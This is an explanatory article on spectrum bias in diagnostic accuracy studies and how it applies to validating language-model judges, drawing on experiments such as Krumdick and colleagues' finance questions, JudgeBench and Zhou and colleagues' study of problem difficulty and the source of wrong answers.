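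The estimate of 4.9 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 37. Only five studies had the extreme design, and they covered just two tests. The inflation was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The review also found that studies that did not enrol patients consecutively had DORs about 50% higher.

These ratios sound larger than the corresponding changes in sensitivity and specificity. The table shows the apparent rates for two tests, assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay equal as they rise.

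| Inflation of the DOR | Apparent rates if both are really 80% | Apparent rates if both are really 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| 1.5 times (patients not enrolled consecutively) | 83% | 92% |
| 3 times (case-control designs in Lijmer and colleagues' review) | 87% | 94% |
| 4.9 times (severe cases and healthy controls) | 90% | 95% |

A threefold inflation of the DOR therefore adds seven points to the measured rates of a test whose true rates are 80%, so more than a third of its errors are missed. This distortion is serious, but much smaller than in some teaching examples. In Usher-Smith and colleagues' hypothetical test for bacterial infection, the case-control study's DOR was about 35 times the population study's.

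The effects also vary a lot around the average. An analysis of 705 studies from 49 meta-analyses found no statistically significant effect of case-control design, and concluded that the size and direction of such effects are hard to predict. Some ways of selecting patients make a test look worse. In the review of 31 meta-analyses, studies that recruited patients because doctors had referred them for the test had DORs about half as high as studies that recruited patients because of their symptoms. The reviewers speculated that doctors don't refer the clearest cases for testing, which leaves mostly uncertain ones in the study.

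Reviews of particular conditions mostly find that case-control studies inflate accuracy estimates, but not always for both sensitivity and specificity. Catalog of Bias cites a review of 151 studies of an antibody test for rheumatoid arthritis, in which the case-control studies overestimated sensitivity. In a review of tests for carpal tunnel syndrome, case-control studies overestimated both. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect results, and that study design and patient mix generally affect sensitivity more than specificity.

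A test's accuracy varies between groups of patients even in studies that don't use a case-control design. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies after excluding case-control ones. They sorted the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by how common the disease was. The odds of detecting the disease in someone who had it were 1.47 times as high in the top quarter as in the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing someone without it were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would therefore have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the top one.

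The threshold model predicts this pattern when a whole population shifts towards illness. Murad and colleagues mention other possible causes, including errors in the reference standard, and they could not examine disease severity directly. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews they took data from discussed spectrum bias or spectrum effects.

### Spectrum effect or spectrum bias?

Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use the term "spectrum bias". Later writers took it from their discussion and came to use it for any difference in a test's performance between groups of patients. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, objected that such a difference is not a bias if researchers analyse it properly. The dipstick does detect more infections in patients with typical symptoms, so a study that reports figures for patients with and without those symptoms has made no mistake.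 They proposed calling the variation a "spectrum effect" and recommended reporting results separately for each group, as far as the sample size allows.

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, kept both terms and proposed a way to tell them apart. They call a difference in sensitivity or specificity between patient groups an effect, and a bias if it also changes the test's likelihood ratios. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). A negative result multiplies the odds by the negative likelihood ratio, which is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. If these ratios differ between groups, a doctor who uses the overall figures will misjudge a patient's chance of being ill.

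Elie and Coste applied this test to cervical smears from 1,781 women in France. All the women had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if it revealed anything abnormal. Some came for routine screening, and others came to a referral clinic after an abnormal smear. The table gives the results of ordinary readings, including results by age and for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer.

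| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 70% | 94% | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Referral clinic | 93% | 60% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| HPV negative | 64% | 93% | 9.3 | 0.38 |
| HPV positive | 95% | 76% | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| Under 35 | 89% | 92% | 11.7 | 0.12 |
| 35 and over | 88% | 87% | 6.8 | 0.14 |

About 5% of the women at screening had the disease. With the likelihood ratio for the screening group, a positive smear raises the probability of disease to about 41%. With the ratio from the referral clinic, the probability would be about 12%.

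Once Elie and Coste allowed for the other factors, setting and HPV status still changed the likelihood ratios but age did not. By their definition, age therefore had an effect without causing a bias. When two pathologists read each smear without knowing the woman's history and settled any disagreements, setting no longer detectably influenced the likelihood ratios, but age did. The gap in specificity between screening and the referral clinic shrank from 34 points to 15, so much of the original gap probably came from pathologists knowing which women had already had an abnormal smear. The doctors who read the x-rays with red dots in Willis's study seem to have reacted to similar information.

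Elie and Coste's distinction has a mathematical weakness. For any test better than chance, the two likelihood ratios determine sensitivity and specificity, since specificity equals (LR+ − 1) / (LR+ − LR−). If sensitivity or specificity changes, at least one ratio must change too. A finding of "effect without bias" therefore means only that the study did not detect a change in the ratios.

A change in a test's accuracy can still affect the reliability of only one kind of result. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive likelihood ratio of 9, and so does a test with 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A positive result is equally strong evidence in both cases, but a negative result is much less reassuring from the second test, whose negative likelihood ratio is 0.58 instead of 0.11. Similarly, an evaluator could become much worse at catching errors, making its acceptances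 less trustworthy without affecting how far its rejections can be trusted.

### A test that barely changed

Unrepresentative controls don't always change a test's measured accuracy much. One example is Xpert, a test for tuberculosis of the spine that detects the bacterium's DNA in tissue or pus. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies and found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity that rounded to 100%. Excluding four studies that had recruited separate control groups raised sensitivity to 80% and lowered specificity to 99%.

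The small rise in sensitivity is well within the margin of error, because the interval for the remaining five studies runs from 59% to 92%. The specificity result is more informative. Xpert almost never gives a positive result without the bacterium's DNA, so it correctly gives a negative result for patients with other spinal diseases nearly as often as for healthy people. Including healthy controls therefore can't inflate its specificity much, since it is already close to 100% in both groups.

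The choice of reference standard made far more difference. The nine studies based the diagnosis on a combination of evidence, such as cultures, tissue samples, scans and the patient's response to treatment. When Ye and colleagues pooled six studies that used culture alone, sensitivity rose to 94% and specificity fell to 62%. Culture often misses spinal tuberculosis because the samples contain few bacteria. When Xpert detected an infection that culture had missed, the culture-based analysis counted the result as a false positive.

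The higher sensitivity is also misleading, because infections that grow in culture tend to have more bacteria, which makes them easier for Xpert to detect. Kohn and colleagues describe the same problem in a study of whooping cough, where 27 of 212 patients with severe coughs had the infection. A polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test, which also looks for bacterial DNA, found 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%. Culture found only eight, and PCR was positive in five of them, so a study that relied on culture would have reported a sensitivity of 62.5%. Among the 19 infections that culture missed, PCR found five, or 26%. A reference standard that detects only the easier cases can produce a spectrum problem even in a representative group of patients.

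### What carries over to evaluators

The arithmetic applies fully to gold sets, since it does not depend on what the cases are. Kohn and colleagues' advice about flawed studies is also useful here. They argue that a test that does badly even when the comparison group is healthy volunteers will do worse when it is patients with similar-looking conditions, so an easy comparison can still reveal a poor test. Similarly, an evaluator that accepts many blatantly wrong answers in a gold set is unlikely to catch subtle ones, and an organisation can reject it without collecting hard cases, though a good score on the same set would be much less conclusive.

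The size of the inflation in medical tests does not predict its size in evaluators. The threefold figure is an average over medical tests, and even among those the effect ranges from severe to undetectable. A language model that grades proofs may have a larger accuracy gap between easy and hard cases than a blood test has, perhaps much larger, or it may have a smaller one, and only experiments on evaluators can show which.

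Medical researchers can also often measure how hard a case is without using the test. They can record a tumour's stage, a woman's HPV status or a doctor's estimate made before the test. Researchers who study evaluators often have to infer difficulty from how much evaluators disagree. That makes it harder to tell whether an evaluator did badly because the case was hard, since the case may have been classed as hard because similar evaluators did badly on it.

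Diagnosing disease differs most from judging essays and research plans in the reference standard. A disease usually leaves evidence that doctors can check independently of the test, by growing a culture, taking a biopsy or following the patient for four years. Essays and research plans often have no such evidence, only the opinions of other experts. Even in medicine, though, Pavlou and colleagues point out that perfect reference standards are rare, and the tuberculosis results show how much a poor one can distort findings.

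The BNP study also has Ransohoff and Feinstein's second fault. Two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure after reading their charts, including the chest x-rays. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the x-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues say this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight. They add that when a study treats the doctor's final diagnosis as the truth, it measures how well a test predicts that diagnosis.

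A gold set built from expert opinion has the same limitation, because an evaluator scores higher when it repeats the experts' mistakes. Lachs and colleagues avoided the problem by taking a culture from every patient, so they could count the infections that the dipstick missed even among patients whose doctors had thought infection unlikely.

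## Experiments on language-model judges and questions they cannot answer

Researchers can have a language model answer a question and also judge other models' answers to it. Whether the model answers correctly then shows how hard the question is for it as a judge, without using any of its verdicts. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to questions about business and finance. Most of the judge models agreed with human experts far less on questions the models had answered wrongly.

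### The finance experiment

Financial analysts wrote 160 questions in two-part conversations, with a worked answer to each. One question is how a two-year telephone lease, starting in April 2023 and costing $21,000 in total, affects a business's accounts for 2023. The correct answer is an expense of $7,875, for nine of the 24 months. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for these, and 15 of the 40 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning, so the researchers rewrote them. One had given the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

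Six models answered all 200 questions, which produced 1,200 responses. Three annotators compared each response with the reference and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The team dropped the 14% of responses without a clear majority verdict, which left 1,036. Five of the six models then served as judges. Each judge wrote out its reasoning and gave five verdicts on every response, and the majority verdict counted.

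In single grading, the judge gets one response and labels it correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it gets a correct and an incorrect response and has to pick the correct one. Krumdick and colleagues ran each of the 604 pairs in both orders and counted a tie if the judge changed its choice. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the human verdicts and those of judges that had no reference answer, from the paper's April 2026 revision.

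| Judge | Single grading, questions it answered correctly | Single grading, questions it missed | Pairwise, questions it answered correctly | Pairwise, questions it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

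Yi 1.5 34B was an apparent exception in single grading, though it judged poorly even on questions it could answer. It was no longer an exception when the researchers reworded the instructions. Its kappa was then 0.25 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.05 on those it had missed, while the other four judges still had gaps between the two groups of questions.

Some of these figures are imprecise. GPT-4o answered 139 of the 200 questions correctly, so its results on missed questions come from about 61 questions, and its 0.16 has a margin of error of ±0.14.

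### How much of the gap comes from the statistic

Part of the gap could arise because kappa depends on the proportion of right answers. That proportion is probably lower on questions the judge missed, because other models tend to miss them too. For the evaluator in the first section's table, kappa would fall from 0.51 to 0.26 if the proportion of right answers dropped from 80% to 20%.

With those invented proportions, the change in mix roughly halves kappa. Llama's kappa fell by almost four-fifths and Phi-4's nearly to zero, so the mix is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The pairwise results are better evidence because every pair contains one right and one wrong response, whether or not the judge could answer the question. The gap also appears in those results, and it is at least 0.40 for four of the five judges.

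Krumdick and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. By this measure, all five judges do much worse on missed questions in single grading, including Yi, which drops from 0.87 to 0.46. But the F1 figures add little, because F1 is even more sensitive than kappa to the mix of right and wrong answers. An evaluator that accepted everything would score 0.89 if 80% of the answers were right and 0.33 if 20% were.

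### What the overall figure hides

GPT-4o's overall kappa in single grading was 0.47, slightly higher than its kappa in either group of questions (0.46 and 0.16). This can't happen with plain accuracy, because overall accuracy is always a weighted average of the groups' accuracies. An invented example shows why it can happen with kappa.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and 80% of the responses to the easy ones are right but only 20% of the responses to the hard ones are. Suppose also that a judge can recognise a hard question but can't tell a right response from a wrong one, and accepts a random 80% of responses to easy questions and a random 20% of responses to hard ones. Its kappa is zero within each half but 0.36 overall. Yi's results have a similar pattern, with a kappa of 0.38 overall but only 0.23 and 0.18 within the groups.

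Researchers often suggest kappa as a safeguard against inflated agreement figures. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of 13 judges, recommends measures beyond percentage agreement because judges that often agree with people can still assign very different scores. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which solves part of this problem, but it doesn't show whether the judge is close to guessing on some group of questions.

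The share of questions that a judge cannot answer can also vary greatly between gold sets. Llama 3.3 70B answered 85% of the MT-Bench questions correctly but only 46% of the finance questions. A developer who validated it as a judge on the MT-Bench questions would see few of the cases it judges badly, but such cases would make up more than half of its work in finance.

### What a reference answer changes

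Krumdick and colleagues repeated the experiment with either the judge's own unchecked answer or the human-written answer as a reference in the judge's prompt. The table gives kappa in single grading on the questions each judge had missed.

| Judge | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
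| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Giving the judges a human-written answer removed most of the weakness. Across all questions, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed better with the experts when it had a human-written answer (0.63) than GPT-4o did without one (0.47).

A reference helps the judges if it is correct, and who wrote it matters much less. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had confirmed, and 0.46 without any reference. Kappa fell to 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, so the judges did worse with a plausible but wrong reference than with none. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a corrupted reference. In one case the reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual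 retirement accounts, and GPT-4o identified the mistake and accepted the correct response.

These gains probably overstate how much better the judges became at recognising correct answers. The annotators had graded against the same human-written references, which they were told to treat as correct, so a judge given the reference was repeating the annotators' task.

### Pairs with objectively right answers

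Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, avoided human verdicts by taking questions from existing tests whose answers software can check. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept only the questions it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes not, and paired a right response with a wrong one. A second model checked the software's verdicts so that correct answers in unusual formats would not count as wrong. Of the 350 resulting pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

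This selection deliberately makes the set hard. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. The judge also can't rely on differences in style between models, because one model wrote both responses.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to answer the question first. With the second prompt, it scored 91.0% on a set of ordinary instruction-following pairs from LLMBar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on JudgeBench and 94.0% on the LLMBar pairs.

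The paper treats 50% as the score of a guesser, which makes the judges look worse than they are. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a failure. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the response shown first would score zero. A guesser would score 50% only if it chose the same response in both orders.

Skywork's 70B judge, a model trained specifically for judging, scored 57.4%. It contradicted itself on another 18.3% of pairs, giving the right verdict in one order and the wrong verdict in the other. Its accuracy per verdict was therefore about 67%.

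### Judges on mathematics

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, tested eight openly available models on three sets of mathematics problems: school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice problems (AQUA-RAT) and competition problems (MATH). Each model answered the problems and judged pairs of answers, including pairs from a single model. The judge had to choose one answer, and the researchers averaged its accuracy over both orders of the answers, so guessing scores 50%.

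When only one of the two answers was right, the best judge, Qwen 2 72B, chose it 86% of the time on GSM8K, 80% on MATH and 73% on AQUA-RAT. The four smaller models, all with fewer than ten billion parameters, scored between 51% and 60%. Across all the MATH pairs, only 30% of the answers Qwen chose were right, but this is a poor measure of its judging because both answers were wrong in many of those pairs.

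The judges were much better at ranking models than at judging individual answers. Qwen identified the better of two models in every comparison except one, between two weak models on MATH. A judge can rank models correctly even if its individual verdicts are unreliable, because small advantages add up over many answers. A developer who validates a judge by its rankings could therefore trust it too much on a particular answer.

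### How close to chance

Whether a judge's accuracy approaches chance on questions it can't answer depends on the task, the judge and the statistic.

| Experiment | Judges | Statistic | Score from guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues, single grading, missed questions | Five | Kappa | 0 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Krumdick and colleagues, pairwise, missed questions | Five | Kappa | 0 | −0.08 to 0.39 |
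| JudgeBench | GPT-4o | Accuracy, both orders required | 25% if it tosses a coin each time | 51% to 57% |
| Stephan and colleagues, one right answer | Four small | Accuracy | 50% | 51% to 60% |
| Stephan and colleagues, one right answer | Four large | Accuracy | 50% | 61% to 86% |

The phrase fits single grading without a reference well, since all five kappas on missed questions were 0.11 or less with the reworded prompt. The phrase doesn't fit the better judges in pairwise grading, because Llama and GPT-4o could still pick out the right answer, though less well. Only Krumdick and colleagues' rows separate out the questions the judge missed, so the small models' scores on mathematics show weak judging in general.

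A judge with a kappa near zero can also be right more than half the time. The invented judge that accepted a random 20% of responses to hard questions would be right 68% of the time, because most of the responses it rejected were wrong, but it would be useless for finding the correct ones.

### Is checking easier than solving?

One objection is that a judge shouldn't need to solve a problem to check an answer. This is sometimes true, as in the prime factorization example from the first section.

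Tan and colleagues tested the idea by having four models both solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the pairs. The two overall scores were close for three of the models. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 57.7% and 56.9%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at judging: it solved 40.3% of the questions and judged 47.1% of the pairs correctly.

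Mathematics and coding show opposite patterns that are not visible in the averages. Every model was better at judging than at solving in mathematics, by 5 to 27 points, but worse in coding, by 14 to 38 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors are easier to spot in mathematics than in programs.

The mathematics result is weaker evidence that checking is easy than it seems, because a judge choosing between two answers can guess. A judge could solve the problem, pick the response that matches its answer when it is right, and otherwise guess. GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the mathematics problems, so with this method it would score about 69% if it guessed at random each time for the two orders of the responses, and 79% if it kept the same guess for both. Its actual score was 75%, within that range. Gemini's score was also within its range, and the other two models scored below theirs.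 None of the four models needed any checking ability beyond its ability to solve the problems to get its score.

Coding may be different because a program has no final answer to compare with the judge's own. Two correct programs can look very different, so a judge that has written a correct one still has to trace the other line by line or run it. Running the program against tests makes checking easy again, but the verdict then depends mostly on the tests.

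The finance questions resemble mathematics more than factorization, because checking an answer largely means solving the problem again. To check an answer about Abigail's telephones, a judge has to know that the accounting rules allow a simplified treatment for low-value items, and then repeat the calculation. A response that applied the wrong treatment could still be coherent throughout.

There is some evidence that judges grade by comparing answers with their own solution. When GPT-4o had its own answer as a reference in pairwise grading, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had missed, because its verdicts followed its own solution more closely. The same figures suggest that without the reference GPT-4o also relied on something other than its own solution, which helped a little on the questions it had missed.

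In other experiments, judges seem to have neither solved the problems nor checked the answers. Stephan and colleagues swapped the final results of two answers, or hid the numbers, and found that judges often kept their original verdicts. A judge that compared the results with its own solution should have changed its verdict after a swap. In the version of their paper published in 2025, they could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from simple features of the text, such as parts of speech. They conclude that judges tend to favour the better model's answers even when those are wrong.

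The claim that judging an answer depends on being able to solve the question is well supported where checking means redoing the work, but false where a quick independent check exists. The coding results also show that a model can solve a problem and still judge answers to it poorly.

### Newer and stronger judges

All the judges in the finance experiment are far behind the strongest models of late 2026. The revised paper kept the same five, because adding models would have required experts to grade a new set of responses.

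Some early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on JudgeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. The extra reasoning raised its score from 69% to 90% on the reasoning questions and from 83% to 100% on coding, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge. This pattern is consistent with judges solving the problems themselves, since longer thinking helps more with a puzzle than with a missing fact.

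These scores don't show whether models still judge less accurately on questions they get wrong themselves. A stronger model can score higher on a fixed set only because it gets fewer of the questions wrong, while judging those as badly as earlier models did.

More recent studies give mixed results, and they measure something different from the finance experiment:

- *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When a language model graded the exam, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners.
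- *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) used a judge with written grading criteria to assess financial models built by AI agents. It matched the consensus of three experts on 86.7% of 460 cases, compared with 89.4% agreement between the experts themselves.
- *MA-Bench* (2026) compared a judge of operational plans with four trained military planners. On the 164 items where the planners had a majority view, the judge's kappa was 0.53, 0.56 and 0.51 on the benchmark's three tiers, so it did about as well on items that require inference as on the rest. Two other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, scored only 0.43 and 0.34 overall.

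The Polish result is what one would expect if a judge has trouble grading an exam that similar models can't pass, but it comes from a single exam. The judges in the other two studies graded against set criteria or items, which is closer to grading with a human-written reference. Their results fit Krumdick and colleagues' finding that such references make judges more reliable, but they provide little evidence about a judge that has to work out the right answer alone.

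*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found near-chance results with a different cause. Three judges rated explanations of why someone's request had been refused. The researchers tested whether the judges gave higher ratings to helpful explanations, meaning those where changing the facts named would get the request allowed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen helpful explanation is rated above a randomly chosen unhelpful one, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

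When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.62. When one of the judges, Luna, was asked directly whether the changes would work, its AUROC was 0.97. Luna could evidently work out the answer, but the first question did not elicit it. A low score on a gold set can therefore reflect the prompt's wording as well as the judge's limits.

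### What else makes missed questions hard

Sorting questions by whether the judge answered them correctly shows where it judges poorly, but not why. A question that GPT-4o missed is likely to be hard in other ways too. The wrong responses to it may contain subtler mistakes, and the right ones may be longer or depend on more steps. A judge could do badly for those reasons even if it knew the answer.

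The human-written references partly address this concern. With the same questions and responses, they raised GPT-4o's kappa on missed questions from 0.16 to 0.81, so the responses were not too complicated for it to assess. But a reference also turns the task into a comparison, which is easier for any judge. The result shows that knowing the answer is enough to judge well, but leaves open whether failing to find it caused the bad verdicts.

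The judges also graded their own responses. When a judge had missed a question, one of the six responses it graded was its own wrong answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own responses more often than other models' responses, especially without a human-written reference. Some of the gap may therefore come from judges favouring their own responses.

For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead of GPT-4o's. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on the original set to 44.8% on the new one, while the other four models lost between one and seven points. The new pairs were therefore somewhat harder in general, but that can't fully explain Claude's much larger drop. Claude may have been unable to solve those questions reliably, or it may have been biased toward its own reasoning.

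The method also sorts questions imprecisely, because each model answered each question only once. A question that a model gets right half the time could land in either group by chance, which would make the groups more alike and the measured gap too small. A better experiment would have each judge answer every question many times, then compare how judges that can and can't solve a question grade the same responses to it from other models.

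The cause matters for improving a judge, but not for measuring its accuracy on questions it answers wrongly itself. If the judge errs because it can't find the answer, a stronger solver should judge better, but if it errs because the mistakes in an answer are subtle or resemble its own, a stronger solver could still accept them.

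## Experiments that vary difficulty and the source of the wrong answers

When a judge can't answer a question, it may struggle to grade answers to it for several reasons, which the finance experiment could not separate. Zhou and colleagues varied two possible causes, the difficulty of the problem and the capability of the model that wrote the answer. They found that judges accept fewer correct answers as problems get harder, while their chance of catching a wrong answer depends mostly on which model wrote it.

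### Fifteen models that solve and judge

The experiment used GPT-4o and 14 openly available models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was both a solver and a judge. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college-level knowledge, and 901 multiple-choice questions that test reasoning in ordinary language.

The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it, which is steadier than whether one judge answered it correctly on one attempt. They drew eight of each solver's 64 responses to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible. The judges saw no reference answer and wrote out their reasoning before each verdict.

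Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. In all three subject areas, the correct-acceptance rate fell steadily as problems got harder, but the error-detection rate showed no consistent trend. This decline also appeared with a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and with two other prompts, one of which included an instruction to solve the problem first.

The wrong responses to easy and hard problems come from different mixes of solvers. Strong solvers seldom fail on easy problems, so weak solvers produce most of the wrong responses to those, whereas all the solvers produce wrong responses to hard problems. If strong solvers' mistakes are harder to spot, this difference alone should lower the error-detection rate on hard problems. Since the rate stays flat as difficulty rises, errors by the same solver may be easier to detect on harder problems.

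Error detection did fall on harder problems for two judges that reason at length, both Qwen3 models that Zhou and colleagues tested in "thinking" mode. They also accepted fewer correct answers on those problems. Many of the strongest models now reason at length, so a developer can't assume that error detection will be as good on hard problems as on easy ones.

### How judges come to reject correct answers

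In one problem from the experiment, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in five different colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball into hers. The chance that the two bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice moved. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered correctly. GPT-4o also counted six balls and two favourable outcomes, but it gave the correct probability as 1/5 and marked the answer wrong.

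To find out how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini look for GPT-4o's own solutions in its written reasoning and check them for mistakes. It found solving mistakes in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. The other 60.9% had some other cause, or a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that faulty solutions are a major cause of false rejections. That is plausible, but a judge that had already decided to reject an answer might also produce a wrong solution to justify the rejection. In the example, 1/5 doesn't follow from GPT-4o's own count of the balls.

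Some false rejections may come from ambiguous questions. Another problem states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The key's answer is "uncertain", presumably because the premises never state that a mammal can't be a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B treated "no" as the correct answer and rejected a response that matched the key. Only 12% of the models' attempts matched the key, so the problem counts as one of the hardest, but the disagreement seems to be about whether common knowledge is allowed.

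A judge that compares answers with its own solution can keep catching mistakes even when it can't solve the problem. Suppose the judge solves a share s of the problems and accepts only answers that match its own. When its own answer is wrong, it has a probability m of matching a given wrong response. Then:

Correct-acceptance rate = s

Error-detection rate = 1 − (1 − s)m

Balanced accuracy = ½ + ½[s − (1 − s)m]

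When m is 0.1, lowering s from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the correct-acceptance rate from 90% to 30%, but the error-detection rate only from 99% to 93%. At s = 0.3, the judge still rejects most wrong answers because it rejects most answers, correct or not.

By the same formula, a judge can do worse than chance. On a three-option question, if wrong responses are spread evenly over the two wrong options, a judge with the wrong answer matches half of them. A judge that never finds the right answer therefore accepts no correct responses and rejects half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25. Zhou and colleagues explain the scores below 0.5 on hard reasoning problems this way, since some of those problems have only three options. With k options and evenly spread mistakes, the judge falls below chance when it solves fewer than one problem in k, the rate expected from random guessing.

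They saw no such scores in mathematics, where two wrong answers seldom coincide. But a problem that leads many solvers to the same mistake could produce them. If m were 0.8, a judge that solved 40% of such problems would still score slightly below chance.

### Where a more capable judge helps

Across all the problems, models that were better at solving were also better at judging. The relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, which the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time. On these problems, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own success rate (correlation above 0.9).

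On hard problems, where the average success rate was 10% to 30%, more capable judges were little more accurate. Balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 in mathematics and did not improve in the other two areas. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. Under the matching formula with a small m, the stronger solver should have scored about ten points higher, so its extra ability to solve these problems evidently did not carry over fully to judging them.

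Judges can also differ in accuracy on problems they all solve. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both answered nearly all the easiest mathematics problems correctly, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the ability to notice subtle mistakes in someone else's reasoning, which solving a problem doesn't require.

A gold set of medium problems would therefore exaggerate how much a developer gains on hard problems by paying for a more capable judge. The levelling off may not apply to the strongest current models, because "hard" here means hard for 15 models that are now old. A judge that can solve nearly all of these problems might be much better at judging answers to them.

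### Who made the mistake

To study the source of the wrong answers, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. They randomly drew one wrong response per problem from each solver, repeated the draw eight times, and averaged the results.

In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The same pattern appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge, including the two reasoning models. The solver's strength had much less effect on how often judges accepted correct solutions. Most judges accepted over 70% of them regardless of the solver, and slightly more when the solver was strong.

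Weak solvers often make mistakes that a judge can detect without solving the problem. In one example, the task was to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes will have an even total. Llama-3.1-8B first wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd. It then counted those cases as even and answered that the total is always even, when the correct probability is 13/18. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution.

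GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong responses for contradictions of this kind, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. The combined rate of these flaws fell as the solvers got stronger. A stronger solver's wrong solution more often follows consistently from an early mistake, such as an overlooked case, so no later step looks out of place.

The design holds the questions fixed, so harder problems can't explain the drop from 68% to 17%, but it doesn't rule out errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a strong solver's "wrong" answer may be right, and a judge that accepts it will seem to have missed a mistake. Keeping only problems that every solver got wrong at least once could make such cases more common. In the most striking comparison, Alibaba also makes both the judge and the stronger solver.

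### Gold sets with outdated mistakes

In these results, the strength of whoever wrote the wrong answers is a second source of spectrum bias, alongside the difficulty of the questions. A gold set of only hard questions can still overstate how well an evaluator detects errors if weak or old models wrote its wrong answers.

Suppose a developer validates Qwen2.5-72B as a judge on Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes and then uses it to filter answers from Qwen3-32B. Suppose also that 80% of the new answers are right and that the judge accepts 95% of those. Because the judge detected 68% of the errors in the gold set, the developer would expect 92% of the accepted answers to be right. But the judge detects only 17% of the new errors, so 82% of the accepted answers would be right, compared with 80% without the filter.

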